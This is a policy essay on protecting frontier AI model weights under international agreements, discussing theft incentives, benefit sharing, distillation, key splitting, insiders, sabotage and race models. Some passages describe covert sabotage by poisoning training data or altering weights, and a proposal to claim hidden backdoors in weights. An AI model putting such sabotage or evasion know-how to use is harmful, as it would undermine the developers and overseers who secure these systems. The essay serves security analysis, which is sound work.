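A rising frontier also stops helping during the pause, because Plan A holds the cap fixed from the mid-2030s until 2040. With lawful growth set to zero, the earlier formula puts a thief that improves its copy by 0.3 powers of ten a year about 32 times above the cap after five years. At 0.12 powers of ten a year, the rate implied by 67 per cent leakage when methods improve by a factor of 1.5 a year, the thief is four times above it. The governments would have to rely on security alone for those five years, because raising the cap would take them towards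 superintelligence before they knew how to control it.

Alexander writes that the network connections out of these data centres would be so slow that copying a model would take decades. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives a limit of about a megabyte a second. At that rate, a five-terabyte model could be copied out in 58 days, and the link could carry more than 300 terabytes in a decade. Copying would take decades only if the model were far larger or the thief could use just a small part of the connection. A thief could well be limited in that way, because customers would bid for space on the link and anyone could inspect what left. There would still be other ways in, and the approved models also have to travel to the inference data centres over much faster connections.

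### What it would take from governments

The AI Futures Project thinks China could plausibly accept Plan A, because China's leaders share some American worries about the speed of AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. One reader objected that the leaders' interests differ from the country's, and that a rich population with its own powerful AI might weaken the party's hold on power. One reply was that those leaders face a worse danger if the United States wins the race.

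The American side may be just as difficult. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario treats the United States as though a president could simply give the orders. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres. Congress controls the money, courts would hear the owners' claims, states influence energy and construction, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. The objection is especially strong against a moving ceiling, because Plan A requires a new decision at every step for a decade, under several presidents, while a halt requires one agreement that holds.

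Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China anyway, since its companies largely build on American progress. But until China joined, the ceiling would not bind the state most likely to steal from American companies, and China could openly develop a stolen model beyond theirs.

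## Sharing access to reduce the motive for theft

A government that can already use the best AI models lawfully, and gets part of the money they earn, has less to gain from stealing one. Forethought explicitly wants its international project to reduce this motive by sharing benefits with countries outside the project, especially those that could steal weights or cut corners on safety to compete. Forethought also thinks sharing the benefits is fairer.

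Sharing discourages theft in two ways. It makes the theft less rewarding, because the thief gains only what a private copy adds to the access it already has, and it gives the thief something to lose if the victim finds out. Theft doesn't pay when

V − A < p × L

where V is the value of a private copy, A the value of lawful access, p the chance of getting caught and punished, and L what the thief would then lose. If p is 10 per cent, the loss must be more than ten times the gain. Since the best intruders often go unnoticed for years, p may be lower still. Sharing therefore has to work mainly by making lawful access nearly as good as a private copy.

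### Use, income and weights

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources for building AI, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the proceeds. It counts both paid interfaces and downloadable weights as access, but the two affect theft very differently.

| What is shared | Motive it weakens | Motive it leaves |
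|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Getting a model's help for companies, hospitals and scientists | Using it in secret, without refusals, or after access ends |
| Income | Making money from the model | Military use, spying, independence |
| The weights | Nearly every motive to steal that model | Getting the next model early |

Companies have so far withheld interface access from some of the countries most likely to steal their models. According to Dennis and colleagues, in January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Syria or Venezuela, and Google and Anthropic excluded nearly the same countries.

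A share of the income removes a financial motive for theft that few states have, since a state without many chips could earn little from a stolen model. The share is mainly useful because it can be withdrawn. It might also reduce racing. Dennis and colleagues argue that if the promise is credible, a country that is behind may do better by investing less in its own AI and taking its share than by gambling on catching up. But they also cite models of competition in which sharing the technology itself increases racing, because a country closer to the leader has a better chance of winning.

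Sharing the weights leaves nothing to steal, but it gives every potential thief what the agreement was meant to protect. A compromise would be to release older models. If the frontier grows fourfold a year, weights released after a year would trail it by a factor of four, and a government could run them unmonitored on its own computers. Everyone else could do the same, so this rules out releasing any model that can do AI research by itself or seriously help with a biological weapon.

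### Forethought's offer to outsiders

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a country outside the project is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not attacked members, by cyberattack or otherwise. Countries in good standing receive part of the project's profits and may buy AI-developed products and access to the models that the project has opened to outsiders. The treaty also promises them a fair share of any resources that AI makes newly valuable, and that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that loses its good standing loses these benefits, and members exclude it from AI-related trade.

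The profit share comes from the 10 per cent of equity reserved for countries in good standing. Half is divided equally among countries and half by population. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get a little under 1 per cent of the total. A country of five million would get about 0.03 per cent, or roughly ten times as much per person. The formula therefore gives the most per person to small countries, which are unlikely to steal a frontier model, and the least to the large ones that could. If the project made $10 trillion a year, China's share would be about $86 billion, less than half a per cent of its present national income. China could get more by buying in as a member.

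The commitment on sovereignty may matter more than the money, because a state that fears an AI-assisted attack may want its own copy of a model for defence. But the countries making this commitment would control the most capable models, and a state outside the group could do little if they broke it.

Losing AI trade would hurt, though less than it first appears. Under the draft, only members may buy frontier chips, so an outsider has no access to lose. Smuggling would also reduce the harm. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) describes a report, based on a government official's account, that the United States believed DeepSeek had trained its V4 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Inner Mongolia, probably in breach of export controls. American officials were unsure how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

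The project's members would also have to agree that a theft had taken place. Removing a country's good standing takes two thirds of the votes, and the victim may be reluctant to show the other members how it identified the thief.

### Publishing the research

Plan A shares more access than Forethought's project. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* treats continued public use of frontier models as a basic requirement, mainly because people learn more about a model by using it than by reading test results. Anyone could also buy computing time in the research data centres and have the same access as a company's own researchers, for example to run experiments on partly trained models. The weights and some of the training data would stay in a database that no human could open.

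Nobody needs to steal a method that is already public, but the weights are still worth stealing, and open research may make them more valuable. Plan A would publish the training code that a thief normally lacks and let the thief's engineers practise on the real systems. Their queries would also be public, so a covert project might reveal itself by asking unusual questions, but it could learn a lot just by reading the answers to other people's queries.

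The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its plan would help covert projects. In its scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. The scenario calls this "a huge gift" to any covert project. The American and Chinese presidents eventually agree to ban the technique, but by then anyone can read the early results.

Some readers of the plan thought the drawbacks of this were too great. One objected that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous. This is a serious problem because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and nobody would have to steal anything. Plan A would limit the danger by banning further advanced open models, but one of its authors said the plan would still work without that ban. Another reader preferred a plan that governments could change later, since they cannot take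 research back once it is public. A third worried that if the agreement collapsed, dozens of laboratories would be close to superintelligence instead of one or two.

The AI Futures Project says that publication also makes companies less keen to look for better algorithms, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". The reader who raised the point warned that companies might turn to methods that work only with their own data or hardware. That would be welcome as far as theft is concerned, because such methods are of little use to a covert project. The team wants regulators to steer companies towards improvements that don't spread easily, such as huge collections of training exercises.

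Secrecy could also create rivals. Even the reader who wanted criminal penalties for spreading AI research accepted that keeping it from foreign governments would encourage them to invest more in their own, and that avoiding this was worth a lot. He proposed stationing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, while keeping everyone else out. A defender of the plan replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it without telling the other.

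Planned Obsolescence supports total openness, but admits that it would require the companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. It predicts a more limited system based on outside auditors.

Open research probably does more harm than good as a defence against theft. By the earlier calculation, it could let a covert project make up its shortage of chips in about seven years, instead of 34 under the strictest secrecy. To offset that, openness would have to make governments far less inclined to start such projects, and there is little evidence that it would. The team favours openness mainly because it considers bad regulation a bigger danger than covert projects. That may well be right, but it is a reason to accept more risk from theft.

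### Copying through the interface

Dennis and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could follow Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that promoted civilian uses of nuclear technology. Sharing nuclear technology also helped some countries move towards building a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

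For AI, the closest equivalent is distillation, or training on another model's answers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about it. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They said that by mid-2026 Z.AI had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 this way to improve its own model's reasoning. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. This is the US government's account of a rival, and even if the Chinese government knew about the copying, it may not have ordered it.

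The American developers did not offer their services in China, but the companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from, and spread the requests over many premium accounts to stay below usage limits. Lawful access would make such copying easier, but perhaps not by much.

Distillation is cheap. At RAND's 2024 figure, the computing for ten billion tokens would have cost less than $50,000. Some of the largest known training sets contain 15 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many, so distillation transfers particular skills such as coding and reasoning rather than reproducing the whole model. Fortune describes this as somewhat reassuring, arguing that laboratories that rely on covert distillation are less likely to overtake the models they copy.

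A ceiling on capabilities would further limit the damage, because shared access can help a covert project reach the permitted level but not exceed it. A stolen copy would still take longer to become outdated.

There are many known cases of distillation and few of stolen weights. This fits the idea that access reduces the motive for theft, since a company that can get most of what it wants through an interface has less need to break in. But distillation is also easier to detect, because it leaves traces in the provider's logs while a good spy leaves very few, so the record would look much the same if access made no difference.

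Some of the defences would undermine the bargain. The agencies advise developers to vary their models' answers, limit how deeply the models reason, and move suspicious customers to weaker models without telling them. If the joint project did this to a partner country, that country could not be sure it was getting the model it had been promised, and a private copy would look more attractive. The agencies also recommend checking customers' identities and sharing records of suspicious traffic, which would damage trust less.

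### Who would still steal

An intelligence service planning a cyberattack wants a model that never refuses and leaves no record for anyone else. Plan A offers very little of this. Only models behind the frontier could run with a full guarantee that nobody stores the conversation. According to a critic of the plan, such use would be capped worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, compared with 100 billion for use without one. He worried about governments spying on citizens, but a foreign ministry would have the same reason to keep its secrets out of data centres that lack the guarantee. The author who replied to him was willing to allow much more private use. That would make lawful access a better substitute for theft, but it would also make distillation and misuse harder to detect.

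A state that fears being cut off may want a stolen copy even if it is happy with its lawful access. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. Other countries must either depend on foreign AI, which exposes them to pressure, or fall behind. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared benefits can end up more vulnerable than before if the provider withdraws them. If a government sees a 5 per cent chance each year of losing access, and the loss would cost 10 per cent of national income, a backup copy is worth up to 0.5 per cent of national income every year, far more than a spying operation costs. The backup's value rises as the country's economy relies more on the shared models.

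Forethought's penalty for theft makes this fear worse, because the project could use the same power to cut off a partner that had stolen nothing. The project could reassure its partners against unfair withdrawal with long notice periods, a short list of permitted grounds and an independent panel to judge each case. But these safeguards would also make it harder to punish a real thief.

Cheaper access hardly changes a criminal group's plans, because the group wants a model for things that a lawful provider would refuse to do. It also gets no share of the profits and has no good standing to lose. Governments could still press the countries that shelter such groups. Forethought's draft penalises a country for its own attacks but doesn't require it to prosecute criminals on its territory. Without that duty, a government could buy a stolen model from a gang and keep its good standing.

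## Joint facilities as targets for theft and sabotage

Shared access will not satisfy every thief, so a joint project also has to be hard to break into. Forethought expects this to be easier if one project has a monopoly, because guards and security engineers would need to protect one developer instead of a whole industry.

### One site or several

Suppose five laboratories each have a 10 per cent chance of losing a model to thieves in any given year, independently of one another. The chance that all five get through the year is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is

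1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If one joint site replaces all five laboratories, the chance of a theft falls as long as the site's risk is below 41 per cent a year. Even a site four times as likely to be robbed as any single laboratory would slightly reduce the overall risk.

But real laboratories buy the same chips, run much of the same software and face the same spies, so a flaw that lets a thief into one may well let them into the others. If a theft from one always meant a theft from all five, the chance of a theft would be 10 per cent a year. To be safer from theft than separate laboratories, a joint site therefore needs an annual risk below a figure somewhere between 10 and 41 per cent.

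The sum also leaves out what the thief gets. A thief who breaks into one of five laboratories gets that laboratory's model, which may be only the third best, while one who breaks into the joint site gets the best model and everything the project knows about building the next one. If the theft from the joint site does three times as much harm, and the five laboratories can expect half a theft a year between them, the joint site does less harm only if its annual risk of theft is below 0.5 / 3, or about 17 per cent.

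A more valuable target will also attract more effort from attackers. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and better access to government protection. But the project might provoke more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to watch. Governments could instead require strong security from several companies. The paper concludes that it is unclear whether one project would make theft less likely overall. Such a project would probably do more to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China, which would want the weights even more.

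Keeping out weaker thieves is still useful, because advancing the frontier gives little protection against criminals with an old model. Advancing the frontier gives more protection against a state, but only if the state cannot also steal the next model, and a joint site offers the least assurance of that.

The number of sites holding the model may also grow again, because a member that fears losing access will want a complete copy in its own country. A thief would then have more sites to target and would need to succeed at only one.

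| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year | What one theft yields |
|---|---|---|
| Five laboratories, 10% risk each | 41% | One laboratory's model |
| One joint site, 10% risk | 10% | The best model |
| One joint site, 25% risk because thieves try harder | 25% | The best model |
| Nine complete copies, 5% risk each | 37% | The best model |
| Nine complete copies, 10% risk each | 61% | The best model |

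If nine founding members each held a copy of the model and guarded it twice as well as the hypothetical laboratories do today, there would be almost as many thefts, and every theft would be of the best model. To keep the total risk at 10 per cent, each member would have to keep its own risk to about 1.2 per cent. The case for concentration therefore depends on the members accepting that most of them will not hold the weights.

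### Protecting weights that people need to use

AI Frontiers describes how a site might be built to resist the most capable states, based on the sealed rooms where American agencies handle secret documents. The computers have no connection to outside networks, nobody may bring in a phone or fitness tracker, and thick walls keep spies from measuring the machines' power use and electromagnetic emissions, which can reveal how a model works. Engineers also check the hardware for any flaws planted before delivery.

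This kind of isolation keeps out remote hackers, but it also keeps out customers, and a joint project would have promised its members the use of its models. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, told AI Frontiers that nobody knows how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract the weights through that connection. Cryptographers have decades of experience showing that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. Nothing comparable exists for AI models, and researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

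A limit on outgoing data is a compromise between isolation and open access. Copying a five-terabyte model would take ten years over a link capped at about 16 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 4,000 tokens of text a second, enough to serve 80 people at 50 tokens a second each. A project that served nine countries would need a far faster link or more copies of the model elsewhere, and either would bring back much of the risk. The limit protects research secrets even less, because a 300-kilobyte report on a new training method would get out in under twenty seconds.

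If technically feasible, Forethought would also have the project encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders part of the key, so that nobody could decrypt the weights unless six founders agreed. The usual way to do this is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Three countries could share a secret number, say 7, so that any two of them can recover it. A trusted machine picks another number at random, say 3, and adds it to the secret once for the first country, twice for the second and three times for the third, giving them shares of 10, 13 and 16. The first two countries can work out that the random number is 3, because their shares differ by 3, and subtract it from 10 to get 7. The first country on its own knows only that the secret plus some unknown number is 10. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that a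 single share reveals nothing about the secret. To require six countries out of nine, the machine uses five random numbers instead of one. The secret would be the short key that decrypts the model's weights, so that the countries don't have to split up terabytes of data.

This works very well for weights in storage. If each founder has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its share to the same thief in a year, the thief has about a one in 16,000 chance of collecting at least six of the nine shares. If each founder held a complete copy instead, the thief would have a 61 per cent chance of getting the model. But a thief can keep stolen shares. If the founders never replaced their shares, the thief would have about a 60 per cent chance of holding at least six after ten years, so the project would have to issue new shares regularly and make the old ones useless.

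The protection largely ends when somebody runs the model, because the founders must first decrypt the weights, and the complete set then sits on machines in a member's territory. Forethought proposes splitting the weights mainly to prevent an American takeover, but half the data centres would be on American soil. Once six founders had agreed to run a model there, the American government could try to copy it, and with a copy it would not need their consent again.

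Better hardware may close part of this gap. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that chips such as Nvidia's H100 already have features that protect a customer's data from whoever operates the machine. If the weights were readable only inside the chip, an administrator could not steal them just by copying a file. But a chip probably could not resist a government that had months to study it in a laboratory.

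The same paper suggests that companies could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, which might be a bluff, to make a thief afraid to use its copy. In a joint project, though, the members would have to trust the same weights that the announcement is meant to make a thief distrust.

Forethought would also spread the data centres among the founders and give every founder's leaders access to kill switches. The draft treaty is looser, since it would allow the half of the data centres outside the United States to be in a single country. If a government took over a data centre, a kill switch could stop it from training or running models there, at least until its engineers bypassed the switch, but could not recover weights that had already been moved elsewhere.

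The plan does not specify how many founders would have to agree to use the switch. If one were enough, a hacker who got into any of the nine governments' systems could shut down the project. If it took six, a government that had seized the weights might finish copying them while the others were still voting.

### Insiders from several countries

People with permission to handle the weights can get past many of these defences. Suppose each of them has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The risk of a theft that year is nearly 10 per cent with 1,000 such people and about 1 per cent with 100. Nevo says most laboratory work does not require direct access to the full model's weights, so a project could keep this group small, and the other staff would not need to live behind a fence.

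Vetting the staff would be slow. According to AI Frontiers, an ordinary American background check can take months or even years, and by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. Hendrycks and colleagues say that more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They consider it implausible that a company could protect its secrets from a superpower, and think that trying would drive away the people it depends on. They would aim instead to keep out terrorist groups and employees who want to release the weights on principle. If they are right, no arrangement of sites will stop China from stealing one model after another, and the theft argument fails in its most important case.

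Dean Ball, then a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that engineers would rather join a start-up than live in rural North Dakota. An exclusive joint project would have one advantage in hiring, because start-ups would not be allowed to build frontier models and its isolated site would be the only place to do that work.

A joint project's mixed membership makes vetting harder, and both Forethought and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wider membership may weaken security. MAGIC would choose its staff by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation. These criteria can conflict. A government might nominate an excellent scientist and ask her to report back in secret, while holding most of the records the project needs to vet her. Loyal employees can also be coerced. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a researcher who visits an adversarial country, where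 officials press her to reveal secrets before they let her leave.

After Edward Snowden took files from the US National Security Agency, the agency began to require two people to approve work with sensitive data. A joint project could pair people from rival countries for this purpose. An American and a Chinese engineer would probably find it harder to steal together than two Americans recruited by the same service, so a mixed staff might be safer in this respect than a national one. Pairing protects files, but scientists could still use the methods they remember in their own countries' programmes.

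### Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large organisation can keep secrets. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The US military kept its nature hidden from 1942 to 1946, though much better from the public than from the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs fled Germany for Britain in 1933. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), a post on the British government blog History of government, he got security clearance in 1941 to work on the British atomic bomb project, and from 1943 he worked on the Manhattan Project in the United States. MI5, Britain's security service, had been warned that he was a communist. One of its officers thought he would pose less risk in America because he would find it hard to meet communists there, and British officials decided not to tell the Americans much about his past. The Americans never asked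 for their own investigation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on Britain's assurance that it had cleared everyone it sent.

By then Fuchs was already a spy. The National Archives dates his offer to the Soviet Union to 1942, and in its *Klaus Fuchs confesses* he recalls that at first he meant only to tell the Soviets that work on a bomb was going on. He worked at the Los Alamos laboratory from August 1944 to June 1946 and gave the bomb's secrets to a courier, Harry Gold. Back in Britain he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the country's atomic research centre, and stayed in contact with Soviet intelligence until 1949.

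A secret American source led investigators to Fuchs, but they found no evidence that a court could use. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, an interrogator confronted him in December 1949. He denied everything, then confessed a month later. On 1 March 1950 he was sentenced to the maximum of fourteen years, based on his confession alone. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb the summer before. According to *History of government*, the case strained nuclear cooperation between Britain and the United States.

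Fuchs benefited from the project being joint because the Americans accepted British vetting without checking it. A project with nine founders would have the same problem many times over unless each could investigate the others' nominees. But a purely American project would have leaked too, since Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Both men passed on knowledge, which a person can carry in his head. Nobody can memorise several terabytes of weights, so a spy in an AI project would find it much easier to give away its methods than its model.

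### A. Q. Khan and the URENCO centrifuges

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded URENCO under the Treaty of Almelo to enrich uranium jointly. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the form that reactors use, and the same machines can make material for a bomb if they spin the gas for longer. URENCO resembles a joint AI project more closely than the Manhattan Project does, because its members shared a valuable and dangerous technology in peacetime under a treaty.

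Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani who had studied in Delft and Leuven, joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory and URENCO contractor, in 1972. His job there involved documents classified up to secret. *Part 1* (2021), a blog post on the affair, explains that all three URENCO governments should have agreed before a citizen of a fourth country saw such information. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that he got his chance to enter the enrichment plant at Almelo in 1974. Concerns about him came to light only in 1975, the year he left. He later ran Pakistan's own enrichment project.

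The partners apparently learned of this late. A member of the British Parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the breach (Hansard, *HC Deb 17 January 1980 vol 976 cc792-3W*, 1980). Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that a Dutch working party had examined how far Dutch officials understood what Khan was doing, and that Britain had received its report in confidence. The three countries' joint committee had discussed the matter in June 1979, according to Hansard.

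According to the published Dutch report, investigators could not conclusively establish that Khan had deliberately taken secret data. Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), a Dutch archive on nuclear power, carries a radio programme's account of the inquiry's unpublished findings. The programme reported that the inquiry had concluded Khan could have gathered all of FDO's knowledge of centrifuges, probably including a newer design called the 4M, and that the government had kept this from parliament since 1979.

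URENCO's designs also spread to Iran and Libya. The Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets* reports that inspectors found an extensive enrichment programme in Iran based on the designs, and that diplomats said equipment in Libya was clearly based on them too. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, Libya's first purchase, in 1997, was enough for at least 220 centrifuges similar to URENCO's earliest model.

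That model was a generation old by then, and URENCO had long since built better ones. This didn't matter to Libya, because even an outdated centrifuge can enrich uranium for a bomb. URENCO's progress had not made the stolen design harmless, so the case is a guide only to AI models that are dangerous at a fixed level of capability.

Khan got in through a contractor's hiring decision, which bypassed the treaty's requirement for every member's consent, so a joint AI project would have to apply its rules to chip suppliers, cloud companies and repair firms as well. It would also need a strict duty to report suspected thefts to all members, since the member responsible would have a strong reason to hide them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes an American system for urgent intelligence as a model for reporting dangerous capabilities inside a national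 project. In its first year, that system cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. It would suit reports of theft just as well.

The Fuchs and Khan cases don't show how often joint projects leak, because both are famous for their leaks. Neither involved a member stealing from its own project, the threat that would worry many founders most. Both men helped countries outside the partnership.

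### Sabotage

A rival that cannot steal a model may try to stop its development instead. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers can already stop each other's AI development, and that this threat should deter any of them from trying to gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI. They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

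"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of escalating measures against a rival's AI project, starting with espionage. The second is covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker spoils the training data or alters the weights so that the finished model performs badly. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the victim may blame bad luck. The later measures are open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

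A single large site is vulnerable to theft and sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that satellites could easily see a possible American project in the desert, and that no current defence could protect it from hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They briefly mention an international "CERN for AI" as a variant of the same monopoly strategy.

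Whether shared ownership would make a site less of a target depends mainly on which countries are left out. If the United States builds AGI with its allies, China faces about the same danger as it would from an American project, or perhaps more, because the allies have pooled their chips. In its paper on a single Western project, Forethought suggests that China might respond by blockading Taiwan. Allied ownership could still help a little, because an attack on a data centre in Germany or South Korea would bring another country into the conflict. Belfield's point about surprise attacks also applies here.

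If China is a member, it would partly own a joint facility and could watch the work there, so it would have much less reason to attack it with missiles. But membership would also give China's employees the access they would need for covert sabotage, which a member might want if it was falling behind and preferred that everyone slow down. Other members would have the same access and could have the same motive.

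Protections against theft can also make rivals more nervous. From outside, an underground, secretive site with vetted staff looks the same whether it is used for safety research or to prepare for a takeover. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that extreme secrecy raises the risk of an attack, and they favour inspections so that rivals don't have to guess how a site is being used. However, each inspector would be another possible spy.

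The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* reported that in March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the firefighting damaged them further. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that Amazon's sites in the two countries were still offline. The drones are far cheaper than hypersonic missiles, and being in a third country did not protect the data centres. MAGIC's neutral site in Singapore would have better relations with its neighbours, but it would be a far more important target.

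Spreading the data centres out makes theft easier but sabotage harder. A thief needs to get into only one of five sites, while an attacker who wants to stop the project has to destroy all of them. If each site independently had a 10 per cent chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing all five would be one in 100,000, though a war would make several losses at once much more likely. Splitting the keys protects against theft but makes sabotage easier. With nine shares and a threshold of six, an attacker who destroyed four shares would lock the founders out of their stored weights, unless they kept spare copies, which a thief could also find.

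Sabotage could also undo the benefit of a rising frontier. If one project makes all lawful progress at the frontier, a government with a stolen copy can get ahead by stopping that project. Stopping five competing laboratories at once would be much harder. In the earlier example, lawful effective compute grew fourfold a year and the thief's doubled. If the thief copies the newest model and then stops the project for six months, the thief will have 1.4 times the project's effective compute when work resumes, and the project will need another six months to catch up.

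## Races among the members of a joint project

Governments that agree to develop AI together, or under a common limit, can still compete within the agreement. A member may not need to steal the weights, because it already helps to run the project. If it leaves with a copy, it starts at the frontier, as a thief would, but it has its own data centres and doesn't have to hide.

### Four ways to keep racing

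Members can use what their scientists learn in the project to build national programmes, as Britain did after the Manhattan Project. Congress cut off the sharing of atomic secrets in 1946, and William Penney, a British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, led the team that tested a British bomb in 1952. In its newsletter edition, Forethought lists a rival AI project, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats that might persuade the United States to share control in the first place. The name refers to the aircraft maker that European countries set up partly to avoid an American monopoly. A founding member whose engineers had spent years in the joint project could make the same threat far more credibly.

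Members and their companies can also compete for influence. In the early 1980s, five European countries planned a fighter aircraft together. France wanted a lighter plane than its partners did, and it wanted the French company Dassault to lead the design. A joint AI project would have similar quarrels, because under Forethought's draft treaty the members choose which company builds the models. If two companies run trial programmes and the one with the better test scores wins the main contract, both have a reason to hurry through safety work, much as they do in the market. Forethought also warns, in its paper on a single Western project, that teams inside one project could race each other.

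A member that expects to gain more than the others from a new technique can press for early permission to use it. In Plan A's scenario, this happens with the Chinese company's models that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a safety case written before release would not cover what a model learned afterwards. The two presidents argue and threaten each other before agreeing on the ban.

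A member may also prepare to leave. France quit a joint European fighter project in 1985 and built its own jet, the Rafale, while the other four countries went on to build the Eurofighter. In an AI project, a government planning to leave might insist on a large data centre at home, put loyal staff in the most important jobs and stockpile chips. Each step has an innocent explanation, so the other members would find it hard to object before the government left.

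### When it pays to stay

Suppose a project has two members, A and B, who each decide whether to stay. If both stay, each gets 6. If only one leaves, it gains a lead worth 8 but loses 3 in profits, trade and chip supplies, so it ends with 5 and its former partner with 1. If both leave, they race and get 2 each, and no project remains to punish either of them. The table gives A's result first.

| | B stays | B leaves |
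|---|---|---|
| A stays | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A leaves | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Staying is stable because neither member gains by leaving alone. But if A expects B to leave, A does better by leaving too. With these numbers, A should stay if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to stay.

Now suppose the project makes its models twice as valuable, and everything doubles except the penalty for leaving.

| | B stays | B leaves |
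|---|---|---|
| A stays | 12, 12 | 2, 13 |
| A leaves | 13, 2 | 4, 4 |

Leaving is now better whatever the other member does, so both leave and get 4 each instead of the 12 each they would get by staying. If the penalty also doubles, a lone leaver gets only 10 and staying is stable again.

More generally, let v be the value of the project's present capability, b the share of it that a member enjoys by staying, d the share it could enjoy by leaving alone, and L the penalty. Staying is stable as long as

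(d − b) × v ≤ L

If d is larger than b, progress eventually makes leaving worthwhile unless the penalty for leaving keeps pace. Unlike a fixed fine, the loss of access to future models would keep pace, provided the project survives the departure and continues to improve them.

The later a member leaves, the more progress it takes with it, but its copy becomes outdated as the project continues to advance. A founder with a twentieth of the project's chips would probably fall behind soon, but the United States, with half of them on its soil, might not fall behind at all. The companies that Forethought names as possible contractors (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) are also all American-owned, so an American exit could take most of the development team with it.

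Members are most tempted to leave the project just before a breakthrough they expect to be decisive, because a government that expects to dominate the others cares little about losing their trade. Forethought's draft may add to the temptation because its rules are only interim, and each member would want a strong national programme when bargaining over permanent rules began.

### What models of AI races assume

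*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the teams dislike one another.

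Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes a win more likely to end in disaster. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the teams settle at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. The model has separate formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three with μ = 2, which means that skill can matter up to twice as much as safety.

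| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any team's skill | If each team knows its own | If every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them. This supports a joint project, and they suggest merging teams to reduce enmity. Extra teams can sometimes reduce the risk, however, when skill matters more and each team knows only its own. Knowledge about skill also makes the race more dangerous, which is awkward for joint management. When every team knows everyone's skill, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, and with no lead it takes no precautions.

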